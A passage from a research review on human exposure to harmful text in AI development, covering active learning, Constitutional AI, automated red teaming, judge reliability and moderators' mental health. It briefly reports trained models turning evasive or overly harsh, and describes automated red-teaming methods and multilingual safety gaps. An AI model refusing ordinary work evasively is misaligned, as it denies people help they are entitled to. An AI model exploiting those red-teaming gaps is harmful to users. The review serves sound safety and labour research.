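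*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison at OpenAI, using text from the company's live products. The team started with 6,000 labelled samples of public text. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 new samples, and the team chose about 2,000 of them for labelling. When the team chose at random, 3.4 per cent contained something harmful, compared with about 40 per cent when it mixed random samples with ones the classifier rated as probably harmful and ones it could not classify confidently.

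The table uses these reports to estimate exposures. For Kirk and colleagues, it covers the Wikipedia pool with 5 per cent abuse.

| Experiment | How items were chosen | Labels | Harmful share | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Whole pool | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Kirk and colleagues | At random, to 90% of full score | 320–370 | 7–8% | 25–28 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Actively, to 90% of full score | 220 | up to 50% | up to 110 |
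| Markov and colleagues | At random | 6,000 | 3.4% | about 200 |
| Markov and colleagues | Actively | 6,000 | 40% | about 2,400 |

The estimates for Kirk and colleagues assume that both methods began with the same 20 comments, half of them abusive, and that half of the comments the active method chose were abusive. On those assumptions, active selection needed about a third fewer labels than random selection but caused around four times as many exposures. It still avoided almost 90 per cent of the exposures that labelling the whole pool would cause, but this reduction depends on stopping early. The longest runs used 2,000 labels, 90 per cent fewer than labelling the whole pool, but with an even split they would include all 1,000 abusive comments in the pool and so prevent no exposures.

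In the OpenAI experiment, active selection improved the classifier more than random selection in every category, but it meant people read about twelve times as many harmful samples. The share of sexual text involving minors rose from 0.24 to 2.42 per cent, or from about 14 samples to about 145. To reduce exposure, active selection would have to reach the same accuracy with less than a twelfth of the labels, and the experiment did not test whether it could. A developer might instead need a fixed number of harmful examples. Finding 2,400 at random would mean reading about 71,000 samples instead of 6,000, but the extra 65,000 would all be harmless.

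The number of labels also understates how often people read each item. At OpenAI, auditors regularly reread ten samples per category that raters had labelled harmful, and ten more that the classifier rated as probably harmful. The team also audited some of the labels that differed from the classifier's predictions. If more than 30 per cent of the audited labels were wrong, people relabelled the whole disputed set.

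Active learning also affects working conditions. Kirk and colleagues found that larger batches required between 150 and 1,100 more labels, so the method works best when people label in short bursts, with retraining in between. A developer with a permanent team may have to pay people to wait during retraining, while one that uses crowdworkers, who take tasks as they appear, can leave them to wait unpaid. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that the items with the least certain classifications may take longer to label or be more harmful to read.

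#### Using generated examples

A developer can avoid some labelling by generating text whose label is known in advance. Markov and colleagues filled insulting sentence templates with the names of either social groups or objects, so how each sentence was built determined whether it was hateful. Adding 69,000 curated, generated examples raised the classifier's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

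The classifier got worse when the team used a less controlled method, in which a language model wrote many examples and each one was assumed to match its instructions. For rare categories such as self-harm, people labelled the generated text, which exposed them to harmful material they would otherwise rarely have seen.

A finished classifier can also prevent exposures by filtering harmful text before other raters or users see it. Neither experiment measured this benefit. If a classifier runs for years on a large product, the benefit could easily outweigh a few thousand exposures during training, although most of the people it protects did not label the data.

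### Replacing human harm labels with a model's

With AI feedback, people no longer have to label harmful outputs for training. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version developed at Anthropic. The researchers wrote sixteen principles about harm, which they called a constitution, and used them as follows.

1. The researchers start with a model that they have trained only to be helpful, using human preferences. It often complies with harmful requests.
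2. They give it a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. After replying, the model receives a randomly chosen principle, criticises its reply and rewrites it. It does this four times, usually with a different principle.
3. They train a new model on the rewritten replies.
4. The new model writes two replies to each prompt. Another model reads both, along with a principle such as a request to choose the less harmful one, and gives the probability that each is the better choice.
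5. These probabilities replace human harm labels in the reward model's training data. The remaining steps are the same as in training on human preferences.

The experiment used 182,831 AI judgments of harm and no human ones, although people still supplied 135,296 judgments of helpfulness.

AI feedback removed the exposures needed for new training labels, but the experiment still relied on earlier exposures for its prompts and new ones for its tests. People had written 42,496 of the prompts in earlier red teaming, when they would also have read the model's replies. To test the trained models, crowdworkers made 8,135 comparisons of harmlessness, for which they read more than 16,000 replies, including some from models with no training against harm.

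Crowdworkers judged the models trained with AI feedback to be less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human harm labels. The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an equally harmless but evasive one. The human labels came from an older task without that instruction, and the models trained on them had probably learned to be evasive. Too much training with AI feedback also made models overly harsh or led them to add stock phrases of reassurance to most of their replies to red-teaming prompts.

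*Constitutional AI* suggested that developers might no longer need "an army of human red teamers". It also warned that the method makes it easier to release models that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

Nearly four years later, Anthropic still uses people for this work. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that workers on data work platforms help improve its models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also describes training meant to align the models with a written constitution, so the company combines written principles with human judgments. The system card does not say how many workers there are or how much harmful text they read, so readers cannot tell from it how far exposure has fallen. OpenAI also still uses large numbers of raters, including the Project Lily contractors.

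### Using models as red-teamers

In automated red teaming, one model writes prompts, the model under test replies, and a classifier flags the harmful replies. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used this method to test a DeepMind chatbot with 500,000 generated questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies (3.7 per cent) as offensive, without anyone having to read the rest.

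The method relied on people having already seen harmful text, because the classifier had learned from conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. When Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with the workers' own, one version of the method matched the workers in both the variety of its questions and the share that drew offensive replies. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies from the chatbot, 37 never appeared in the workers' dataset. The workers tended to be more direct, with 36 per cent of their questions themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent of the generated ones. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two approaches find different faults and should complement each other.

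In automated red teaming, attacks can become less varied when researchers train the attacking model to succeed more often. In the most successful version, the chatbot gave offensive replies to more than 40 per cent of questions, but 78 per cent of the questions contained the same word. A high success rate may therefore mean only that a model has found the same fault thousands of times. Several later methods reward the model for trying new attacks. Researchers were still studying the problem in November 2026, when *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argued for tracking the range of attacks alongside their success rate.

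Automated attacks now succeed more often than manual ones. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed attempts at Crucible, a set of red-teaming challenges. Users succeeded in 47.6 per cent of cases when working manually, 63.1 per cent when combining manual and automated work, and 76.9 per cent when using automation alone. These figures probably overstate the benefit of automation, because users chose their own methods and the 3 to 5 per cent who automated anything may have been more skilled than the rest.

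*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes large savings in time and cost from automation, and recommends combining automated tests with human oversight. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents, each successful test cost at most $0.10 to generate, and generating more tests kept producing new combinations of risk and strategy.

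At that price, human review of a test can cost more than generating it. Suppose a reviewer earns $15 an hour and spends one minute on each successful test. Each review then costs $0.25, at least two and a half times as much as generating the test. Developers therefore have a financial reason to skip the review. Skipping it would spare people some exposures but leave the classifier's mistakes in place.

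### Who checks the automated judge

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model. Only 13 papers used human labels.

Wan and colleagues then had eight automated methods judge the same replies. The methods ranged from a search for refusal phrases to language models with detailed instructions. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 replies and counted 48 as harmful. The team measured each method's agreement with these labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.81 for a language model with written criteria to 0.21 for OpenAI's moderation tool, which grew out of the work of Markov and colleagues.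 The moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 harmful replies and flagged 45 others, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

The choice of judge could even reverse a conclusion about which model was safer:

| Judge | Attacks that succeeded on Llama 2 | Attacks that succeeded on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

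#### Disputed cases

If automated judges settle the cases on which they agree and a person reviews the rest, the person reads much less but may still see most of the harmful text. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight methods rejected 918 replies and accepted 10, which left 112 in dispute. Reviewing only those 112 would reduce the reading by 89 per cent but exposures to harmful replies by only 19 per cent, because the 112 included 39 of the 48 harmful replies. More than a third of the reviewer's reading would be harmful, compared with less than 5 per cent before, so the work would be shorter but much more intense, as in active learning.

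People labelled replies from only the less successful of two attacks. All eight methods judged the other attack successful at least 60 per cent of the time, so labelling its 1,040 replies as well would probably have exposed people to hundreds more harmful replies.

#### When judges can be trusted

Some checks have given better results. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a model judge and a human who could not see the judge's labels each labelled 185 replies in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 on whether the model had unsafely complied with a request. Two model judges in the same paper agreed on 95.2 per cent of replies but had a kappa of only 0.67, because most replies were harmless and judges can easily agree on those. A developer who reports only the percentage of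 agreement may therefore make a judge look more reliable than it is.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with human labels and found that the judges became unreliable when the attack, the model being tested or the type of harm changed. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise found that disagreement between judges varies with the kind of harm and the safety criterion. Red teaming is meant to produce unfamiliar outputs, so a judge that worked well before may need new human checks.

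Human ratings have flaws too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings differed by as much as 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording. Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge technical material. Wan and colleagues noticed in their own labelling that a person who can program can tell whether harmful code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. A low kappa can therefore reflect a human mistake or a reasonable disagreement over what counts as harm. More human labels would not necessarily fix this, and asking a few people with relevant expertise could require fewer exposures than asking many without it.

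#### Whether more failures mean more review

How many replies people need to read depends on the purpose of the review. To find out how often a classifier raises false alarms, they can read a random sample of the replies it flagged. About 400 are enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, whether the classifier has flagged 18,444 replies or a million. Estimating the rate separately for each of six kinds of threat would take about 2,400. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses experts to audit a sample drawn from different groups of findings.

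Checking for harmful replies that a classifier missed takes much more reading but exposes reviewers to harmful text less often. If one in every thousand replies the classifier passes is harmful, a reviewer has to read about a thousand of them to find one. Perez and colleagues suggest making the classifier more sensitive to reduce such misses, but this produces more false alarms, which people may have to sort out.

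Automated red teaming is useful because it finds varied faults, but more varied faults take people more reading to understand and repair. A model that finds a thousand different faults creates far more work for reviewers than one that repeats a single successful attack a million times. Perez and colleagues sorted the failures they found into 100 clusters of similar questions, so a developer could begin with a few examples from each instead of reading all 18,444. They warn against ignoring small clusters, because a failure that is rare in testing may be common in use.

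### Harms that automated judges leave out

An automated red-teamer usually searches for harms that someone has already listed. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that this explains much of its advantage over people on standard tests. It can search the list more thoroughly, but it is unlikely to reveal that a harm is missing from it. Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and they failed to detect dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, a problem that more tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed.

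To look for a similar gap in AI testing, Gaikwad gave Llama 3.1, an openly available model, the same harmful requests in six languages. None of the 75 replies in English was unsafe, but 35 of the 375 in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but mistakes in translation or judging may explain part of it, because a computer translated the prompts and a small model judged the replies. In one group of prompts, 24 per cent of Yoruba replies were found unsafe, but this figure is based on six replies that no Yoruba speaker had checked. The experiment took about two hours on a laptop and exposed people to almost no harmful text, but confirming its results would require speakers of those languages to read the replies.

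If developers wait for users to report the missing harms before adding them to the list, users encounter those harms first. Gaikwad points out that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, so they are also likely to overlook some of the same people.

Besides knowing a language, human raters can point out harms that preset categories miss. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people of varied age, gender and ethnicity to rate 1,000 AI-generated images and, optionally, explain their ratings. The raters' 5,372 comments often described harms outside the set categories of bias, sex and violence. They mentioned fear more than any other emotion, sometimes about images they had rated as harmless.

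Wang and colleagues also used a language model to identify the moral concerns in these comments. In a test on 5,000 Reddit posts labelled by trained people, the model found only 42 per cent of the posts that expressed concern about care and 20 per cent of those about purity, which is related to disgust. A developer who used such a model in place of the 637 people would probably miss many of their reasons for objecting to an image.

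Including more points of view requires more exposures. The participants made about 32,000 ratings of 1,000 images, or 32 per image, whereas one label per image would have required only 1,000 ratings. Each person saw only about 50 images, which limited the burden on any one of them.

Human labels can also leave out minority views if a developer keeps only the majority's answer. Markov and colleagues cite research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about hate speech, and they warn that majority votes can suppress the views of marginalised groups. Only about 5 per cent of their own training samples were in languages other than English. An AI judge trained on majority labels will apply the majority's view to every new output, without human raters to record other views.

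To find out what an automated judge misses, developers need people from the affected groups to read harmful outputs, including abuse aimed at those groups. Automation is therefore likely to spare English-speaking raters first. The remaining harmful outputs may go to a smaller number of people whose languages and experience are harder to replace.

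## Surveys and clinical studies of content moderators

Some people will still have to read harmful outputs despite automation, and the best evidence on how such work affects them comes from content moderators. Surveys have repeatedly found high levels of distress, affecting from about a quarter to more than half of moderators, depending on where they work, how researchers recruited them and which score counts as distress. Clinicians have examined far fewer moderators, in groups that differed widely.

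### What the questionnaires measure

The three main surveys measure general psychological distress with the CORE-10 (Clinical Outcomes in Routine Evaluation) questionnaire. People rate ten statements about the past week, such as having felt tense or anxious, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (most or all of the time), for a total of 0 to 40. The statements cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself. *Frequency of Self-reported Unpleasant Events and Harm in a Mindfulness-Based Program* treats a score of 11 or more as clinically significant. *Two Sides of the Coin*, a study of college students, describes 11 to 14 as mild distress and 15 to 19 as moderate. Researchers also link scores of 13 or more to clinical depression.

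The CORE-10 does not identify the cause of distress, so a moderator going through a divorce could score as high as one distressed by watching assaults. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) therefore devised a second questionnaire, the Secondary and Vicarious Trauma Scale, in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. Vicarious trauma resembles secondary traumatic stress but also changes how people see themselves and the world. People rate the scale's 17 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover thoughts (most people are not trustworthy), emotions (I often feel sad) and intrusion (work is hard to separate from private life).

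The trauma scale has no agreed cutoff between ill and healthy people, so researchers can use it to compare groups but not to determine how many moderators have trauma. Its scores also tend to rise and fall with CORE-10 scores (the correlation was 0.77 in a later survey), so high scores on both are not much stronger evidence than a high score on one.

Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, distinguish scales clinicians use to diagnose a person from scales researchers use to understand a job. They reviewed 143 studies that tested such scales in related occupations and found serious gaps in the regions where much content review takes place. The same score may therefore mean somewhat different things in Manila, Nairobi and London.

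### Moderators at one company

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed moderators at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Of its roughly 200 moderators, 160 answered. Most were men, most lived in Asia, and on average they had done the job for 21 months.

Their average CORE-10 score was 10.69, just below the clinical threshold. Of the participants, 24.4 per cent (39 people) had moderate to severe distress, and 33.75 per cent (54 people) scored at or above the level linked to depression. On a separate wellbeing scale, 28.8 per cent scored low, compared with about 15 per cent in community samples. The abstract gives "over a quarter" for moderate to severe distress and "a quarter" for low wellbeing, the reverse of the detailed results, so it may have the two swapped.

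The high response rate limits how much the missing answers could change the result. The rate of moderate to severe distress across the whole company would be about 20 per cent if none of the 40 or so people who did not reply had it, and about 40 per cent if all of them did.

How unusual these moderators are is less clear. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2 per cent of students had moderate to severe distress, but those students were British. They also cite a general population average of 4.7, less than half the moderators' average. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general population average on the same scale as 9.9, which would be close to the moderators' average. The lower figure is easier to reconcile with a clinical threshold of 11, but the claim that moderators have twice the normal level of distress depends on it.

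This was also a fairly mild moderation job. About three quarters of the moderators had seen hate speech and about a third had seen child sexual abuse material, but for 44 per cent, content they found distressing came up less than once a month or never. More than half had moved from customer support, and half of those said their wellbeing had improved since.

### Distress and the frequency of exposure

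Spence and DeMarco divided the moderators by how often they saw distressing content: daily (46 people), weekly or monthly (43), and less often or never (71). They then compared the groups' scores, adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job.

| Comparison | Extra CORE-10 points | Extra points on the trauma scale |
|---|---|---|
| Daily, compared with weekly or monthly | 4.49 | 8.68 |
| Daily, compared with less often | 4.68 | 8.90 |
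| Weekly or monthly, compared with less often (by subtraction) | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Nearly all of the difference is between moderators exposed daily and those exposed less often. An extra 4.5 points would take someone from just below the clinical threshold to the top of the mild range. The estimates are imprecise, however, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first comparison runs from 0.59 to 8.38 points. Many moderators also cope with daily exposure. From the counts Spence and DeMarco give, 16 of the 46 moderators exposed daily (35 per cent) scored below the clinical threshold, compared with 75 of the other 114 (66 per cent).

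The pattern looks like a threshold below which exposure does no harm, but it could also arise if every exposure did equal harm. Someone who sees distressing content every working day has at least 240 exposures a year, while someone who sees it weekly may have about 50. If each exposure did equal harm, most of the gap would lie between those two people. The two less exposed groups would differ by roughly 0.7 points, and a survey of this size is too small to distinguish 0.7 from 0.19. "Daily" could also mean one distressing item a day or a hundred. The result therefore doesn't show whether spreading exposure or concentrating it does less harm.

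The result also doesn't show that exposure caused the distress, because everyone answered the questions only once. The survey questions were about content that moderators found distressing, and someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more content distressing. The moderators with the worst material may also have had the strictest targets or the least helpful managers, which would explain some of the extra distress.

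The earlier survey by Spence, Bifulco and colleagues suggests that working conditions may matter. Moderators with daily exposure were again more distressed than those with less than monthly exposure, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for whether people had supportive colleagues, were told that their work mattered and felt bad about taking breaks. Good conditions may protect people, or bad conditions may have caused the distress. Alternatively, heavy exposure may make people withdraw from colleagues, in which case adjusting for colleague support would hide part of the harm that exposure caused.

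Two other studies compared moderators' symptoms with how much they were exposed to distressing material. Abdelkadir and colleagues asked African moderators to rate their exposure on a seven-step scale, from rare to multiple times a day. After adjusting for other factors, they found that CORE-10 scores were 0.9 points higher per step, or 5.4 points from the bottom step to the top, close to Spence and DeMarco's estimate. In *I've Seen Enough*, by contrast, the hours a day moderators spent on distressing material did not reliably predict symptoms, though most of them spent similar hours, about four or less.

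### The earlier survey and a misquoted figure

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 213 people who started it, 188 completed the CORE-10. Among those who completed it, 34.6 per cent had moderate to severe distress, and 47.6 per cent scored at or above the level linked to depression. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, the paper on red-teamers' mental health, reports a much higher rate of moderate to severe distress, 93.1 per cent of 188 moderators.

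The two figures come from the same survey. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites the paper by Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, which reports that 6.9 per cent of participants scored in the healthy range. Subtracting 6.9 from 100 gives 93.1, so the higher figure almost certainly comes from counting everyone outside the healthy range as moderately to severely distressed.

| CORE-10 range | Earlier survey (188 people) | Spence and DeMarco (160 people) |
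|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Low to mild | 58.5% | 51.3% |
| Moderate to severe | 34.6% | 24.4% |

Most of the 93.1 per cent had low or mild distress, and about 40 per cent of the whole sample scored above the healthy range but below the clinical threshold. *When Testing AI Tests Us* also calls the distress persistent, although the CORE-10 covers only the past week. The correct figure is still twice the rate among the British students.

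There is a smaller risk of double counting. Spence and DeMarco say their work replicates two earlier studies, but the second, *Content moderator coping strategies* (Spence, Martellozzo and DeMarco, 2024), uses the same 213 people. The three papers therefore contain two samples, and overlapping teams collected both. Spence and DeMarco acknowledge that they are replicating their own work with data they cannot share.

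The difference between 34.6 and 24.4 per cent is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. If it is real, recruitment may explain part of it, since people whose work has upset them have more reason to answer an open invitation. Respondents to the earlier survey were also older, more often women and more often in Europe, and had moderated for more than four years on average.

### African moderators and people who have left

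In 2026 Abdelkadir and colleagues published a survey of 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok through outsourcing companies. The moderators' average CORE-10 score was 21.9, and 55 per cent scored about 20 or more. Spence and DeMarco's figure of 24.4 per cent uses a lower cutoff, which includes everyone with at least moderate distress. The survey gives enough detail for a comparison at that cutoff only for the 44 people who were moderating TikTok at the time, 64 per cent of whom had at least moderate distress.

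Abdelkadir and colleagues treat the 10.69 from Spence and DeMarco as a global figure. They compare their own average with it and conclude that African moderators are worse off than moderators elsewhere. But the 10.69 comes from a single company with unusually mild work, so the 11-point gap between these two groups of workers doesn't establish a difference between Africa and the rest of the world.

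More frequent exposure probably explains only part of that gap. About two thirds of the African moderators saw distressing content several times a day, while fewer than a third of those at Spence and DeMarco's company saw it daily. Even if every African moderator saw such content daily, the dose result would explain only about three of the 11 points. Worse content and heavier exposure within each day could explain some of the rest.

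In interviews, 15 of the moderators described their working conditions. Some had answered advertisements for translation or customer service jobs and learned what the work was only when training began. Many had moved to another country for the job and then worked on expired permits, which left them afraid of the police and unable to visit home. Confidentiality agreements and the shame attached to watching such material kept them from talking about the work.

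Recruitment may also have raised the scores. The researchers reached moderators through online groups, with help from members, and people with grievances may be more likely to join such groups or to respond. The same contacts let the researchers reach people an employer's survey would never reach, including those who had left. The team included former moderators, one of them a clinical psychologist.

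Former moderators were more distressed than current ones. The 34 former TikTok moderators had an average distress score of 21.1, compared with 17.2 for the 44 current ones. The 49 former Meta moderators averaged 25.9, and 78 per cent of them scored about 20 or more, compared with 47 per cent of the former TikTok moderators. The researchers did not approach current Meta moderators, because the company had kept its new site secret and might have watched them closely.

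Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of long-term trauma. Distress was no lower among moderators who had left longer ago, which fits that view. However, the most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to leave. Losing an income also causes distress, and former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those who had not. Former moderators who recover may also leave the groups where the researchers looked for them. Only a study that follows the same people before and after they leave the job could separate these explanations.

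### From questionnaire scores to diagnoses

*I've Seen Enough* is unusual in using both questionnaires and clinical interviews, and in comparing moderators with other workers. Its first sample was 166 moderators, whom the researchers sought in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On the questionnaires, which cannot establish a diagnosis, 25.9 per cent passed the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5 per cent passed the one for depression. Among the 90 people who reported a trauma of the kind that a PTSD diagnosis requires, the PTSD figure was 47.8 per cent.

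The second sample was 45 workers in the Seattle area. Nineteen were moderators, and the other 26 labelled data or provided technical support and did not expect to see distressing material. The two groups had similar pay, hours and education. Clinicians in training, supervised by licensed psychologists, interviewed everyone.

| Result | Moderators (19) | Comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD on questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
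| PTSD at interview | 5% (1 person) | 0% |
| Probable depression on questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder at interview | 16% (3 people) | 0% |
| Past major depression at interview | 58% | 27% |
| Hazardous drinking on questionnaire | 11% | 38% |

The questionnaire suggested PTSD in five moderators, but the interviewers diagnosed it in one. Questionnaires pick up sleeplessness, low mood and bad memories whatever the cause, while an interviewer has to establish a qualifying event and connect the symptoms to it. A ratio based on five people is far too uncertain to apply elsewhere, but if it did hold, a survey result of 26 per cent would mean a true rate of about 5 per cent.

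In the comparison group, nearly a third of people with ordinary data and support jobs also had probable depression, as measured by questionnaire, so most of the 42 per cent of moderators with probable depression might have had it without doing moderation work. The researchers note that customer support is itself stressful, which makes these workers an imperfect baseline.

The clearest differences between the groups also need careful interpretation. *I've Seen Enough* reports that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this is based on three moderators and no comparison workers having one. It also reports much more severe PTSD symptoms among moderators. Interviewers rated these symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying trauma, and all 19 moderators had, but only one of the 26 comparison workers. The other 25 were counted as zero, whatever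 their symptoms. The moderators' average was about 5 on a scale that goes up to 80. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in depression.

Microsoft paid for the research but, according to the researchers, had no part in its design or analysis.

#### A patient in Barcelona

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history who came to a psychiatric clinic in Barcelona after five years as a moderator. At work she had viewed content showing sexual assaults and the sexual abuse of children. For a year she had suffered daily panic attacks, intrusive images of what she had seen, insomnia and nightmares. She avoided her own son and was intensely afraid for his safety. Therapy and an antidepressant helped somewhat, but most of her symptoms persisted.

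The case is some evidence that the exposure caused the patient's illness, because her symptoms began afterward and matched what she had seen. General stress at work could explain insomnia, but it would not easily explain why a moderator who had seen children abused became afraid to be near her child. A single case cannot show how common such an illness is.

#### The diagnoses in Kenya

The largest set of clinical diagnoses comes from litigation in Kenya against Meta and its contractors. More than 140 Facebook moderators had been diagnosed with severe PTSD, according to a December 2024 Guardian report quoted by Abdelkadir and colleagues. The report attributed the PTSD to exposure to material that included murders, suicides, child sexual abuse and terrorism.

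Claimants are a poor sample for estimating how common an illness is, because moderators who felt well, or who wanted to keep working in the industry, had little reason to join the claim. Everyone involved also knows that a diagnosis will help the case. The diagnoses may still be correct, but this is a reason to want a second examination by someone the claimants' side did not choose.

The diagnoses do set a minimum rate of severe PTSD. If 1,000 people had done the work and the diagnoses are correct, at least 14 per cent of them would have developed it, even if nobody outside the claim was ill. The true rate could be much higher, since some people who are ill never sue. A group this large also makes it difficult to dismiss cases like the one in Barcelona as freak events.

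The cause of the claimants' PTSD is harder to establish. The diagnosis requires a traumatic event, but a moderator from a country at war may have lived through violence as well as watched it. The claimants also shared an employer, so the effects of the material are hard to separate from the effects of how the company treated them. A court may have to decide what caused one person's illness, whereas a researcher would want to know how many similar people fell ill without seeing the material.

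The interviews in Seattle have the opposite bias, because those moderators were still in their jobs and most earned at least $90,000 a year. Neither the one diagnosis among 19 of them nor the 140 among Kenyan claimants gives a good estimate of the rate among moderators in general.

### People missing from the samples

Surveys of current staff miss everyone who has left, which can hide much of the harm. Suppose that 40 of 100 moderators become seriously distressed and half of those resign. A survey of the remaining 80 would find 20 distressed people, or 25 per cent. Even a perfect response rate would not remove this survivorship bias. It could affect Spence and DeMarco's results and those of *I've Seen Enough*, which accepted only people who were still working and had been in the job for at least three months.

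It may also explain why Spence, Bifulco and colleagues found no link between distress and years in the job. Moderators may get used to the material, but the researchers raise another possibility, that those who stay are the people it affects least.

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 new moderators in resilience training at the outsourcing company TaskUs, where the researchers work, but had results for only 131 after 11 to 16 months. The researchers could not tell whether the others had resigned, had declined to answer or had not yet worked there long enough. This missing data limits what the study can show about changes over time. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk before hiring them, so its moderators may be more resilient than most people before they start the job.

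None of these studies measured people's mental health before they began moderating. The high rate of past depression among the Seattle moderators could therefore mean that the work made them ill, or that people with a history of depression are more likely to take such jobs. A convincing study would test people before their first shift and follow them for years, including after they leave the job.

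Because such studies are scarce, *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) turns to professions such as emergency dispatch, journalism and social work. Gonzalez and Matias cite a review of 15 studies in which 45 per cent of people who worked with refugees and other displaced people had secondary traumatic stress. But social workers meet the victims and can help them, while most moderators can only classify what they see and move on. That distance might protect moderators or make them feel helpless.

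### What carries over to AI raters

The findings about working conditions are probably the ones that best apply to people who rate model outputs. Gonzalez and Matias report daily quotas of 100 to 1,000 items, and one platform where moderators had to review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each. A rater with a similar quota has just as little time to recover between items, whether a person or a model produced them. Confidentiality agreements, guilt about taking breaks and a lack of supportive colleagues do not depend on the source of the material either.

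Evidence from people who saw real victims, such as the patient in Barcelona and the Kenyan claimants, is much less relevant to most raters. Knowing a victim is imaginary probably helps, but it may not remove the stress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. They knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress, even when she communicated only by text. These signs were weaker than when they could see and hear her. The experiment measured stress at the time, not lasting illness.

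Raters do not always have this protection. Some, like the Copilot contractors, see real people, and Gonzalez and Matias point out that people who evaluate AI systems may not know whether the material they see is generated. Hate speech is another exception, because a slur against the reader's own group can hurt the reader whether a person or a model wrote it. Hate speech was also the most common harmful material at Spence and DeMarco's company.

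That company is probably the closest match in other respects too for an ordinary rater, who occasionally comes across something harmful among harmless tasks. The African survey is a better guide for people who label violent or sexual material all day for an outsourcing company. *Trauma behind the algorithm*, a 2026 study of work with violent content, describes the material that data annotators review as similar to what moderators see.

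The PTSD diagnosis may not apply to people who rate AI outputs. The American manual that defines PTSD accepts exposure through a screen only if it is part of the person's work, and it refers to details of a traumatic event. If a model invented the assault that a rater read about, no such event took place. A rater could have the same nightmares as a content moderator and still not meet the definition, so a study that counted only PTSD cases might miss much of the harm to raters.

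## Studies of people who rate and red-team AI models

The findings of the few studies of raters and red-teamers seem to conflict. In 2022 Anthropic reported that people who provoked or reviewed harmful outputs enjoyed the work and felt little distress. In later interviews, red-teamers at technology companies described guilt and intrusive thoughts. Both accounts may be true, because the studies differed greatly in the people they covered, the hours those people worked and the questions they were asked. None of these studies can show how common serious harm is.

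### Anthropic's red-teaming study

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the people who produced the red-teaming data that Bai and colleagues used to train Anthropic's early models. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online tasks) and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. These workers made 38,961 attacks, each a conversation in which the worker tried to get a harmful reply from a model.

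Workers first wrote a short description of their plan, then talked to the model for up to about four turns, each time picking the more harmful of two replies. Afterwards they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations, usually each on a different topic.

Showing workers a second reply at each turn provided comparisons for a reward model and gave the workers another chance to find faults. Ganguli and colleagues expected this to double how quickly workers found them, which is nearly right if harmful replies are rare but too optimistic if they are common.

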